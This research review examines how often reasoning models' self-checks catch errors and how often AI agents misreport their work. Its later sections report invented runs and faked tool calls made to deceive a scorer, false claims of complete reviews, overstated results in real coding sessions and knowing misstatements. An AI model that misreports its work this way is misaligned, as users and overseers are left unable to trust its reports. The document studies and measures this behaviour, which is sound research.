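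The checks along the way also look more productive. When a model explicitly contradicted one of its earlier steps, 84% of the new steps were correct, compared with 64% of the steps they replaced. Most of the overruled steps were therefore already correct, according to the Gemini model that judged them, and many of these corrections apparently repaired nothing. Lee and colleagues also found that 79.6% of faulty steps never contributed to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach, which it can do without noticing the error.

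Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, define a self-affirmation reflection as a redundant step that affirms what the model has already written, often after correct reasoning. They used Qwen2.5-72B to find these steps in solutions to 500 mathematics problems, and its labels matched hand labels 80.6% of the time. When a model was run repeatedly from the point where such a step begins, it sometimes started checking and sometimes continued without a check. Blocking the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19%, with little change in accuracy.

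That result suggests that many of the passages are dispensable, but what they affirm can still be wrong, as it is in the paper's opening example. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange 3 mathematics books and 5 English books on a shelf if the books of each subject must stay together. There are two blocks, so the answer is 2×3!×5!=1,440. In the trace, the model expresses doubt about its approach, puts the mathematics block in any of 6 positions, gets 6×3!×5!=4,320 and writes "Yes, that's correct." But 4,320 is the number of arrangements in which only the mathematics books have to stay together, so the check that the paper presents as a superfluous affirmation is wrong at that point in the trace.

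### Why "confirmatory" does not mean "empty"

Suppose a model checks 1,000 results, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong. It catches half of the wrong ones and never flags a right one, so it changes 75 results and leaves 925 alone. Most people would consider this a useful checker, even though 92.5% of its checks are confirmatory.

A checker that does nothing at all would score 100%, and a perfect one would score 85%. The whole range between useless and perfect is only 15 points wide, and it gets narrower as the model gets better. In general,

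confirmatory share = 1 − (1 − a) × c − a × s,

where a is the share of checked results that are right, c is the catch rate and s is the share of right results that the check spoils. (This leaves out wrong results that become wrong in a different way.) With no spoiled results, the formula gives these confirmatory shares:

| Results that are right before the check | Catch rate 0% | Catch rate 10% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 100% |
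|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 96% | 80% | 60% |
| 85% | 100% | 98.5% | 92.5% | 85% |
| 95% | 100% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 95% |

When more than 90% of self-checks confirm the result, we can infer something about how well a weak model catches its errors, but almost nothing about how well a strong one does. If 60% of the results are right, the checks catch fewer than a quarter of the errors. If 95% are right, the checks could be catching any share of the errors, from none to all.

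In the study by Long and colleagues, the human expert found that 54 of 482 rechecks were corrective. This count doesn't show what share of errors the rechecks caught, because that depends on how many of the tested results were wrong. If 85% of the results were right, about 72 were wrong and the rechecks caught 75% of them. If 70% were right, about 145 were wrong and the rechecks caught 37%.

Repetition lowers the corrective share further. If a trace gives the answers 341, 351, 351, 351, 351, and 351 is correct, the first check corrects the error, but three of the four reflections are still confirmatory. DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated an answer 6.3 times per trace on MATH500, which makes about 2,670 reflections over 500 traces. Its first answer was wrong in 24 of the traces. If its checks had corrected all 24 at the first attempt and changed nothing else, the corrective share would have been 0.9%.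 In this case, a figure of "mostly below 2%" therefore can't distinguish a checker that corrects no errors from one that corrects all of them.

Some of the checks in these studies are surely empty, but the proportion of checks that change nothing is not evidence of that.

### Estimating the catch rate

Kang and colleagues report how often the first candidate answer and the final answer were right, and from these we can work out how much of the available room for improvement the checking used:

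net repair = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) ÷ (1 − first-answer accuracy)

Qwen3-8B, for instance, went from 81.2% to 84.7%. It gained 3.5 points out of a possible 18.8, a net repair of 19%.

The figure is net because a check can also lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, which lowers accuracy. Qwen3-8B got 812 of 1,000 first answers right and ended with 847 right. It would have the same accuracies whether it repaired 35 wrong answers and spoiled none, or repaired 65 and spoiled 30. The true catch rate can therefore be higher than the net repair, but not lower.

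*REIN* (2026) reports both how many wrong answers reflection repairs and how many right ones it spoils, though in a different set-up. The model reflects on a complete draft answer and may withhold it if it seems unreliable. Reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts, a catch rate of 11.0%, and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones, or 0.9%, for a net repair of 60 out of 747, or 8.0%. The spoiled drafts offset about a quarter of the repairs, despite the low spoiling rate, because there were many more right drafts than wrong ones.

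The table below gives net repair figures for the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied. Its first three columns of numbers are averages over all five problem sets.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair | Net repair, MATH500 | Net repair, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 4% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 2% |
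| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | −3% |

The averages range from 7% to 19%, but results differ widely between problem sets. On MATH500, checking corrected 29% to 67% of the wrong first answers. On AIME 2024 it brought almost no improvement, and one model ended up slightly worse than it started. Results on AIME 2025 were similar, at 2% to 10%, and those on OlympiadBench fell in between, at 12% to 28%.

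One encouraging explanation for the gap is that mistakes on easy problems are often slips, which a second look can catch. On a hard problem, a wrong answer is more likely to come from a wrong idea, and a check that relies on the same idea will reach the same answer.

The less encouraging explanation is that many of the repairs on MATH500 are artefacts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so they are easy to recognise and mark, but many answers on MATH500 and OlympiadBench are fractions, formulas or intervals. If gpt-oss-120b mistook an unfinished expression for the first answer, or the marking program rejected a correct answer written in an unusual way, the trace would appear to contain an error that the reasoning model then corrected. People rejected about 6% of the candidates they inspected. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got only 4.8% of its first answers on MATH500 wrong, so a handful of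 misread candidates could account for much of its 67%. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the published tables don't show how much each contributes.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such checks may be artefacts. The study sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, nearly all from DeepSeek-R1, into seventeen kinds of mental process, such as deduction, planning and self-monitoring. Humans labelled 9,841 of the steps, and an automated method based on Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest. The study also examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, QwQ, make after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, all by changing their format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

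It is not quite clear how many wrong answers DeepSeek-R1 had the chance to correct. If the count covers all of the model's mathematics traces in the study, more than 150 of which ended in a wrong answer, the catch rate is about 3%, or zero if formatting errors are excluded. The checks mostly repeated the same reasoning. Few steps were labelled as examining why an attempt had failed, although the automated labels are least reliable for such rare categories. The models were able to fix at least some of the errors, since they corrected most of a sample when Chen and colleagues prompted them to reflect in more depth.

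*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the first complete solution in a trace with the later ones. Its percentages exclude traces in which both were right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, the first solution was wrong and stayed wrong in 79.9% of the remaining cases and became right in 7.1%, so later solutions corrected about 8% of the wrong ones. Across the five models, this rate works out to 5% to 8% on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The paper gives the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong as 75% to 83%, but that calculation uses the wrong denominator. The figures in its table imply 92% to 99%.

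In the same table, later solutions turn right answers wrong far more often than they turn wrong answers right, which is hard to believe. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the rates are 15.5% and 5.4%. If that carried over to the final answers, stopping the model early should raise its accuracy by about four points. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar, cutting the trace off once the answer had settled, and accuracy went from 61.1% to 61.3%. Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 and found that its accuracy rose by 2.9 points after the first answer. Later solutions may well contain more errors than first ones, but models don't seem to adopt them as final answers that often.

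Another estimate comes from an experiment that suppressed rechecking. Whenever a model was about to recheck something, including an intermediate result, Long and colleagues inserted an instruction to move on. Averaged over five problem sets, this lowered three models' accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, which means that rechecking had prevented 7% to 9% of the wrong answers the models would otherwise have given. The intervention did not stop every recheck, so the full effect may be somewhat larger.

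For hard mathematics, most estimates are below 10%, even though the researchers used quite different methods. For easier problems, the estimates vary much more and the data are worse.

A low catch rate can understate how often checks detect errors, because a model may detect an error and fail to repair it. For example, a model can reject 341 as wrong, try again and get 331, which is also wrong. This counts as a failure to repair, although the check exposed the error. No study seems to have measured detection separately for written checks in ordinary traces.

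### What nobody has counted

None of these studies reports what share of self-checks are wrong, circular or unexecuted, and no other published count seems to exist. The researchers recorded what happened to the result after a check. To measure that share, someone would have to read each check and judge whether the working is correct, whether it relies on the result it is testing, and whether there is any working at all.

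Lee and colleagues come closest. They looked at steps on which the model passed judgement and had Gemini decide whether the steps were correct:

| The model's remark about the step | Steps that were correct |
|---|---|
| Favourable ("Looks good") | 78.1% |
| Uncertain | 66.2% |
| Unfavourable | 45.6% |

The remarks clearly carry some information, but more than one in five of the steps that the models approved were faulty, either in themselves or because they built on an earlier error. That fraction isn't the share of false checks, because the figures don't separate a "looks good" that follows a careful calculation from one that follows no calculation at all. Some of the 78.1% of approved steps that were correct will also have had an empty check, like the tick after 17×23=391.

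Jiang and colleagues call a reflection incomplete if the model begins it and then goes straight back to its reasoning, which is similar to an unexecuted check. Their measure of completeness fell by 68% between Qwen3-8B's first and last solutions in a trace. An incomplete reflection gives no verdict, so it doesn't give a false one. The researchers also inserted hints that there was an error early in the trace. The model sometimes responded with what they call a fake correction, changing some of the wording but continuing with the faulty logic. It did this 32% of the time while working on its first solution and 64% of the time during later solutions. Because the model was responding to hints, these figures don't show how often models make fake corrections unprompted.

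The data for a proper count may already exist. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 long traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Its annotations divide each trace into sections and mark where a reflection begins, whether the section contains an error, and whether it helps to reach the right answer. Researchers could use them to find reflections that follow an error and see how many expose it, or to find reflections that contain errors themselves. The usefulness label would help less, because a sound check of a correct result may not bring the model closer to the answer. Identifying circular and unexecuted checks would require new labels.

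Unexecuted checks would be the hardest to label. Luo and colleagues could use a simple rule because their agents work by typing computer commands, which are all logged. A check counts only if the agent obtains outside evidence, for instance by running a test or opening the file it has produced; stating that the work "looks correct" is not enough. A calculation in prose leaves no such log, so an annotator can say only that the trace shows no working.

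### Which models the figures describe

Almost all of these numbers come from open models released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, many of them small. None of the trace counts includes a leading closed model. Chen and colleagues say they chose open models because these give direct access to the unaltered reasoning. Developers of the leading closed models have generally shown users a summary instead. Summaries are no use for counting self-checks because they may omit a check, tidy it up or reduce thirty lines of working to "verified the result".

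Lee and colleagues argue that closed models probably behave much the same way, since the open models they studied had similarly structured traces despite their different origins. They may be right, but two models with similarly structured traces can check equally often and still differ greatly in how many errors they find.

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with MiniMax-M2, the newest model in this group, and found that self-monitoring went together with right answers in its traces, unlike in those of the earlier models. MiniMax-M2 got 93.9% of the problems right, compared with 86.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and wrote about three times as many steps. Chen and colleagues read the link between monitoring and right answers as a sign of more effective monitoring. It could also arise if MiniMax-M2, like most of the models in *First Try Matters*, simply checks more on easy problems, which it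 gets right anyway.

For closed models, the available evidence comes from asking models to reflect. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, write trick questions for a psychological test. The models then had to explain why particular questions had failed to meet the rules and try again. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the new questions that failed had the same type of fault as before. Some repetition is expected if one fault is very common. Even so, these models had already been told that something was wrong, whereas a model checking its own work in a trace has to discover that itself.

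## How often do models report runs and tests that never took place?

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In 71 of more than 1,000 conversations, or roughly 7%, the model said that it had run code on its own laptop. It had no laptop and no tool for running code, so these are clear examples of checks that never took place. Transluce was investigating the model's truthfulness, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use, and o3 is now several generations old.

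### What a log can settle

A model's claim that "I ran this in Python" is false if a complete log contains no run. Such a log can also disprove a claim to have read a file, because a model can only read text that is in its input. The lack of a written check doesn't disprove a tick in the model's reasoning in the same way, because the model may have done the check without writing it out.

Confirming that a run or test took place requires a record from the system rather than the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that earlier Claude models frequently wrote out both a tool call and its result when no tool was connected. Someone reading only the model's text could mistake this for a log.

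Agents may even fake tool calls on purpose. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluator METR's investigation of agents that were trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with the transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

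A genuine log shows which commands ran but not always what they achieved, so it leaves some room for argument. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that said an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while an automatic detector flagged it. This disagreement is still much narrower than one about what a model may have computed silently.

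### When the tool does not exist

The simplest way to provoke an invented run is to ask a model for one it cannot do. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used 500 prompts that asked a model to run code, read a file or query a database when it had no tool for doing so. Another 500 left out something the task needed, such as an attachment. Mythos Preview invented things less often than the other Claude models in both sets. It consistently said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

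The comparison is unfair to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the older models, because Anthropic had picked prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. The test also uses only single requests, and an agent may be more likely to report a tool call it never made after making many real ones in a long job.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training makes invented tool use more common. They wrote 296 requests that each needed a particular tool, gave the model being tested no tools, and had another model judge whether it made one up. They then trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tool-calling tasks with the same data and reward. Only one version had to write out its reasoning before acting.

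| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Requests on which it invented a tool | Score on the trained tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is due more to the reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. But the last column shows that the version that reasoned also learned the tasks much better, which may also explain the rise. A model that has learned that calling tools helps may try to call one even when none is available. Comparing the two versions at the same score would help separate these explanations.

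Invented tool use also rose when the researchers trained the model only on school mathematics, with no tools involved, so practice in calling tools can't fully explain the increase. But the effect was much smaller when they compared finished Qwen3 models with written reasoning off and on. The rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 8.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is 4 and 11 extra requests out of 296.

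The increases were larger in a second test, which gave the model one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. However, this test also counts attempts to use the irrelevant tool, so its figures can include misguided calls to a real tool, which are not invented runs.

Reasoning training can make small models make up tools more often, at least with some training recipes. But Mythos Preview, which also reasons at length before answering, rarely seems to do this.

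### When one call would settle the matter

Models also skip checks that they could easily make. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B tables of five candidates, each table with one relevant field missing, and asked whether exactly one candidate met a set of conditions. In the prompt, Bronder told the model that missing meant unknown, prohibited unstated assumptions, and offered a single tool call that would reveal the value. The model could answer that a particular candidate was "established" or that the answer was "not established".

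To find unsupported answers, a program tried every value the missing field could take. If the correct answer depended on that value, the model needed to make the call, and an "established" verdict without the call was unsupported even if it was correct. Qwen made the call in 469 of 512 responses and gave an unsupported verdict in 33 (6.4%). Google's Gemma 4 made the call in all 512 and gave no unsupported verdicts.

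In these 33 cases the model did not claim to have made the call, so they are skipped checks rather than invented ones. The difference is small in practice, because "established" implies to the user that the evidence has been gathered. In one trace, Qwen stated that the missing field could change the result, then treated the unknown value as a "no" and announced a winner. Bronder also classed six of 34 traces as predicting the result of the call instead of making it, but did not keep the records behind that count.

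Bronder then returned to the exact point at which each of the 33 verdicts appeared and supplied a reply from the tool. There were three versions of this reply, which differed by a single character:

| What the reply showed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| The verdict was wrong | Withdrew it in 33 of 33 cases |
| The verdict was right | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |
| Nothing, because no value came back | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |

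Qwen could evidently use the evidence once it had it, but it failed because it never requested it. The third row also suggests that another turn has little effect without new information, although Bronder did not test what happens when a user challenges the verdict.

In a separate run of 64 such cases, the model gave unsupported verdicts in 21. Ten of these were wrong and 11 were right by luck, so a grader that looked only at the answers would have missed more than half of the skipped checks. When a program detected these verdicts and fetched the missing value, the model corrected all 10 errors and kept the 11 correct answers.

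The comparison between the two models is limited because every task in the 512-response runs required the call, so a model that always calls a tool, needed or not, would get a perfect result. Bronder also ran Gemma with the sampling settings chosen for Qwen. Qwen's failures depended heavily on chance, since they occurred on 31 prompts, and on 29 of those only one of the two attempts failed.

### When the check takes real work

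Agents that work by typing commands seldom skip checking altogether. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the ten agents sought outside evidence about their first complete solution in 99.53% of runs, although their software did not instruct them to. Even listing a file to see that it exists counted as seeking evidence. Missing checks therefore explain almost none of the undetected errors. Most of the wrong solutions that went undetected had passed a real check that was too weak.

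Stronger agents were not better at detecting their own errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong first solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.8%, perhaps because the mistakes a strong agent still makes are harder to see. GPT-5.5 was much better at repairs, fixing about 75% of the errors it detected, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The results differ when a proper check requires reading a large set of files. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, which produced the earlier finding that coding agents often skip files they were supposed to review. It contains five jobs: planning work from a software team's backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Twelve agents did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs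 involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The files for each job fit within every model's input limit, and the agents were asked to report how they had scoped their review.

The researchers compared these reports with the transcripts. They counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file unopened in 774 runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of them, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Claude Fable 5 made the false claim in 39 of the 53 runs where it left files unopened, while Grok-4.6 did so in only 8 of 82 but didn't mention the gap in another 54.

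We can use these counts to estimate how reliable a claim of completeness is. Suppose the agent claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where it opened every file. Then there would be 775 such claims, and 47% of them would be true. Agents made the claim in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, so its discriminating power would be 1 ÷ 0.528, or about 1.9. If agents didn't make the claim in some of the complete runs, both numbers would be lower.

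The files also contained planted defects, which show what a user stands to lose:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (77%) |

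Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that opened everything. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, so false claims don't themselves cause misses. Detection depends on what the agents read. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim does harm after the review, because the user has no reason to look again.

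These rates do not apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each report claimed full coverage, but the list of unopened files came from the transcripts alone.

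Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in most of the rest. Avoiding made-up actions, such as o3's claim to have used a laptop, seems to be quite a different skill from accurately reporting tedious work.

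Developers now look for this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5's 39 false claims on OverclaimBench don't contradict this, because a measure that covers many kinds of misbehaviour can be low overall while one kind is common on a particular sort of task.

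### Reports from ordinary coding work

All of these tests use tasks that researchers set up, whereas Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared them with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57 of those. They counted a claim only if the records contradicted it or fell short of something it clearly asserted, so a missing test alone did not count against an agent.

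Few of these claims are likely to report invented runs. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged an agent and the agent had conceded. Only 13 misreported what the agent had done and 21 misreported the outcome of a check, about 10% together. In 69.3% of cases, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after running real tests. In one example of what this report calls a weak check, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and said it "should start normally", but the user's next attempt hung.

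Some of the 21 misreported outcomes also followed a real run. One agent ran a code checker but filtered its output down to a summary line, then reported "All clean." A later run showed a formatting error.

The 10% figure may well be too low for invented checks, because the collection includes only cases where a user noticed a problem. Users are less likely to notice that a reported test never took place than that a plugin hangs, especially if the code happens to work.

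Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, including cases where agents claimed a reviewing agent's approval when no such review had taken place. This study counts severe cases per session, while the other counts any unfaithful claim in a report, which helps explain the gap between 2% and 37%.

### False belief, guesswork and knowing misstatement

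A log can prove that a report is false without showing why the model wrote it. The model may have misread something, guessed, or had the correct information available and written something else. Each explanation requires different evidence.

For a *false belief*, something in the model's input should have misled it, and correcting that input should change the claim. In one session from the Mythos Preview card, the model reported that a training run had finished with 100% of its target. The user doubted this, and when the model reread the figure, it realised that it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. An agent can be misled in a similar way by its subagents, which are other agents it starts and delegates work to. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them, so a main agent may repeat a false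 report that it has no reason to doubt.

With *guesswork*, by contrast, nothing in the input settles the matter, so the claim is likely to vary between attempts, as Qwen's unsupported verdicts did. Another session in the same card provides an example. A user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, and the model said that it does. A little later its trace reads "Let me check", but instead of running a test, the model quoted outdated documentation from memory and reversed its answer. It ran a test only when the user asked for one, which took a single request, and the request succeeded.

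The claims about o3's laptop could have arisen this way too. People often write that they ran something on their laptop, and a model trained on their text can produce the same sentence where it seems to fit.

*Knowing misstatement* is the hardest to establish, because a log that contradicts the report doesn't show that the agent knew the report was false. In OverclaimBench, the record of tool calls was in the agent's own input, but an agent can write its report without consulting that record. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in a way that doesn't require inferring intent. An experimenter could stop an agent just before it claims a complete review and ask which files it hasn't opened. A correct list would show that the agent could have reported the unopened files, but not that it was aware of them when it wrote the claim.

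A trace in which the model states that it did not run the test, followed by a report that the test passed, would be much stronger evidence. The Mythos Preview card describes a similar case. While optimising a program, the model repeated about 160 measurements, mostly of identical code. In its notes, it wrote "same code, lucky measurement" and gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, yet it recorded an outlier of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". The runs did take place, but the notes show that the model had the information to know the result meant little. The faked tool calls in the incident that METR investigated are also hard to explain as mistakes, because the agents were testing ways to deceive a scorer.

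Researchers can also tell a model to say something false and see whether it complies, which removes most of the doubt about what it knows. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 follows such instructions more often than the company's other recent models, and that in some circumstances it asserts claims it knows to be false when a system prompt asks it to. The agents in OverclaimBench had no such instruction, and it is not known why they claimed a complete review.

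## Does the written check affect the answer?

A model can write a correct check and then answer as if the check were not there. To detect this, some researchers change the text of a step and see whether the answer changes. Others examine the model's internal state to see whether it already had an answer before it wrote the step. Both kinds of test suggest that a lot of written reasoning has little effect on the answer. But a sound check of a right answer isn't supposed to change the answer, so the results are hard to interpret for self-checks.

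### Altering a step and watching the answer

Zhao and colleagues measure the effect of a step with the True-Thinking Score. They use early answering, which means they cut the trace off right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. They then change the numbers in the step by up to 3 and record the probability again. The wording stays the same, so any difference should come from the numbers. If a step has no numbers, they delete it instead.

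This comparison can miss the effect of a self-check. Suppose a trace solves the pencil problem correctly and then adds "Check: 230+161=391, and 391−40=351." Garbling the check leaves the original working intact, so the model may still answer 351 even if it normally relies on both. In a forum post about the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues call this an "or" relation, because either the check or the earlier steps would be enough to give the answer. They therefore repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps, so that only the check still supports 351.

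The score combines the two comparisons:

necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, because a step that pulls the model away from its answer also has an effect. Here are some invented probabilities for two models that both end their traces with 351:

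| Earlier steps | Self-check | Model A: probability of 351 | Model B: probability of 351 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.940 | 0.980 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.700 | 0.104 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.100 | 0.100 |

For model A, necessity is 0.04 and sufficiency is 0.60, so the check scores 0.32. The check would look almost useless if judged by necessity alone. For model B, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 0.004, so the check scores 0.002. Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, so model B's check is decorative even though its arithmetic is correct.

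A step can also score near zero because the model can answer without the trace. If a model can compute 17×23−40 directly from the question, it may give 351 a probability of 0.98 in all four conditions, and then every step scores 0.

On MATH, a set of school competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, were decorative. The share was nearly 60% for the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, and most of the decorative steps were calculations. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces, the model's accuracy largely held up, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Deleting many steps together is a useful test because the score measures each step separately, so two steps that can each replace the other might both score low even though the model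 needs one of them.

The paper gives examples of decorative self-checks but not their overall share. The forum post gives shares for older and smaller models. About 12% of self-check steps scored below 0.005 for a Qwen-2.5 model, and 21% for a Nemotron model. So most self-checks had some measurable effect, but 0.005 is a very low threshold. In one of the paper's tests, steps scoring up to 0.03 behaved much like steps scoring zero.

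One decorative check comes after a model calculates that the side of an octagon is 10√2−10, or about 4.142 inches, and rounds this to 4.14. The model then writes that it will compute the length more accurately, gets 4.1421356, and rounds to 4.14 again. The check could have exposed a rounding mistake, but there wasn't one, and it isn't obvious what effect the check should have had.

### Making a model use a check it had ignored

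Cases where the check should have changed the answer are more worrying. Zhao and colleagues collected traces in which the model followed altered earlier steps to a wrong answer despite a correct but decorative self-check. They then tried to make the model use the check.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states of steps with very high scores and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. They then added this difference to the hidden states of the ignored check at a single layer, a technique called steering. Steering at the most effective layer led the model to answer correctly in about 51% of cases. The wording of the check had not changed, so in those cases the model could use the check but by default did not.

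The 51% figure is a best case because the researchers chose the layer based on its result. They also report no random push for comparison in this test. In related tests, random pushes of the same size changed 2% to 22% of answers in tests meant to make a model follow a step, and 21% to 77% in tests meant to make it ignore one. This test is closer to the first kind, so disturbing the model probably doesn't explain all of the 51%.

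### What early answering misses

Early answering gives the model no chance to act on what it has just written. This matters for checks because they often begin with a sentence that contains no result, such as "let me convert it to decimal and see."

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a trace in which the model's decision to recheck determines the final answer. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs no zero in front of it. The model then decides to recheck, converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430 and works out that this takes 19 bits. It notices the conflict with 20, checks the conversion again and finally traces the difference to the leading zero.

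To measure the effect of a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they keep only the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place, and then they compare the two sets of answers. Measured this way, the sentence that begins the conversion sharply raises the chance of a right answer. Early answering does not detect this effect, because at that point the model has not yet done the conversion and still answers wrongly.

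The True-Thinking Score relies on early answering, so it probably undervalues sentences that start a check. In 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, Bogdan and colleagues found that planning and expressions of doubt affected the final answer more than calculations did, while early answering gave the most weight to calculations. They excluded everything after the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of runs, so their results leave out many of the confirmatory checks at the end of a trace.

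### Reading the answer before the model writes it

The alternative is to look inside the model. At its last layer, a model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows roughly what token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses this method on nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, the researchers read off the probability of the correct answer and count the model as committed if that probability exceeds 0.3. They compare this with whether the correct answer has appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of about 168,000 detected mismatches, 58.0% were what the paper calls confabulated steps, in which the model has supposedly settled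 on an answer but continues to write as if it were still deciding. In one trace, a model takes ten steps, all correct, to calculate the average speeds of five runners and find the fastest. The lens gives the right name a probability of 0.97 from the first step.

The 58% is less clear-cut than this description suggests. A step counts as confabulated if the lens and the text disagree and the probability of the correct answer moves by less than 0.02, whether or not the lens is ahead of the text. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, the answer usually appeared in the text before the lens detected it, so a step could count as confabulated even if the lens showed no commitment to an answer. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces that did not meet the paper's test for settling early, which requires the lens to be at least two steps ahead of the text.

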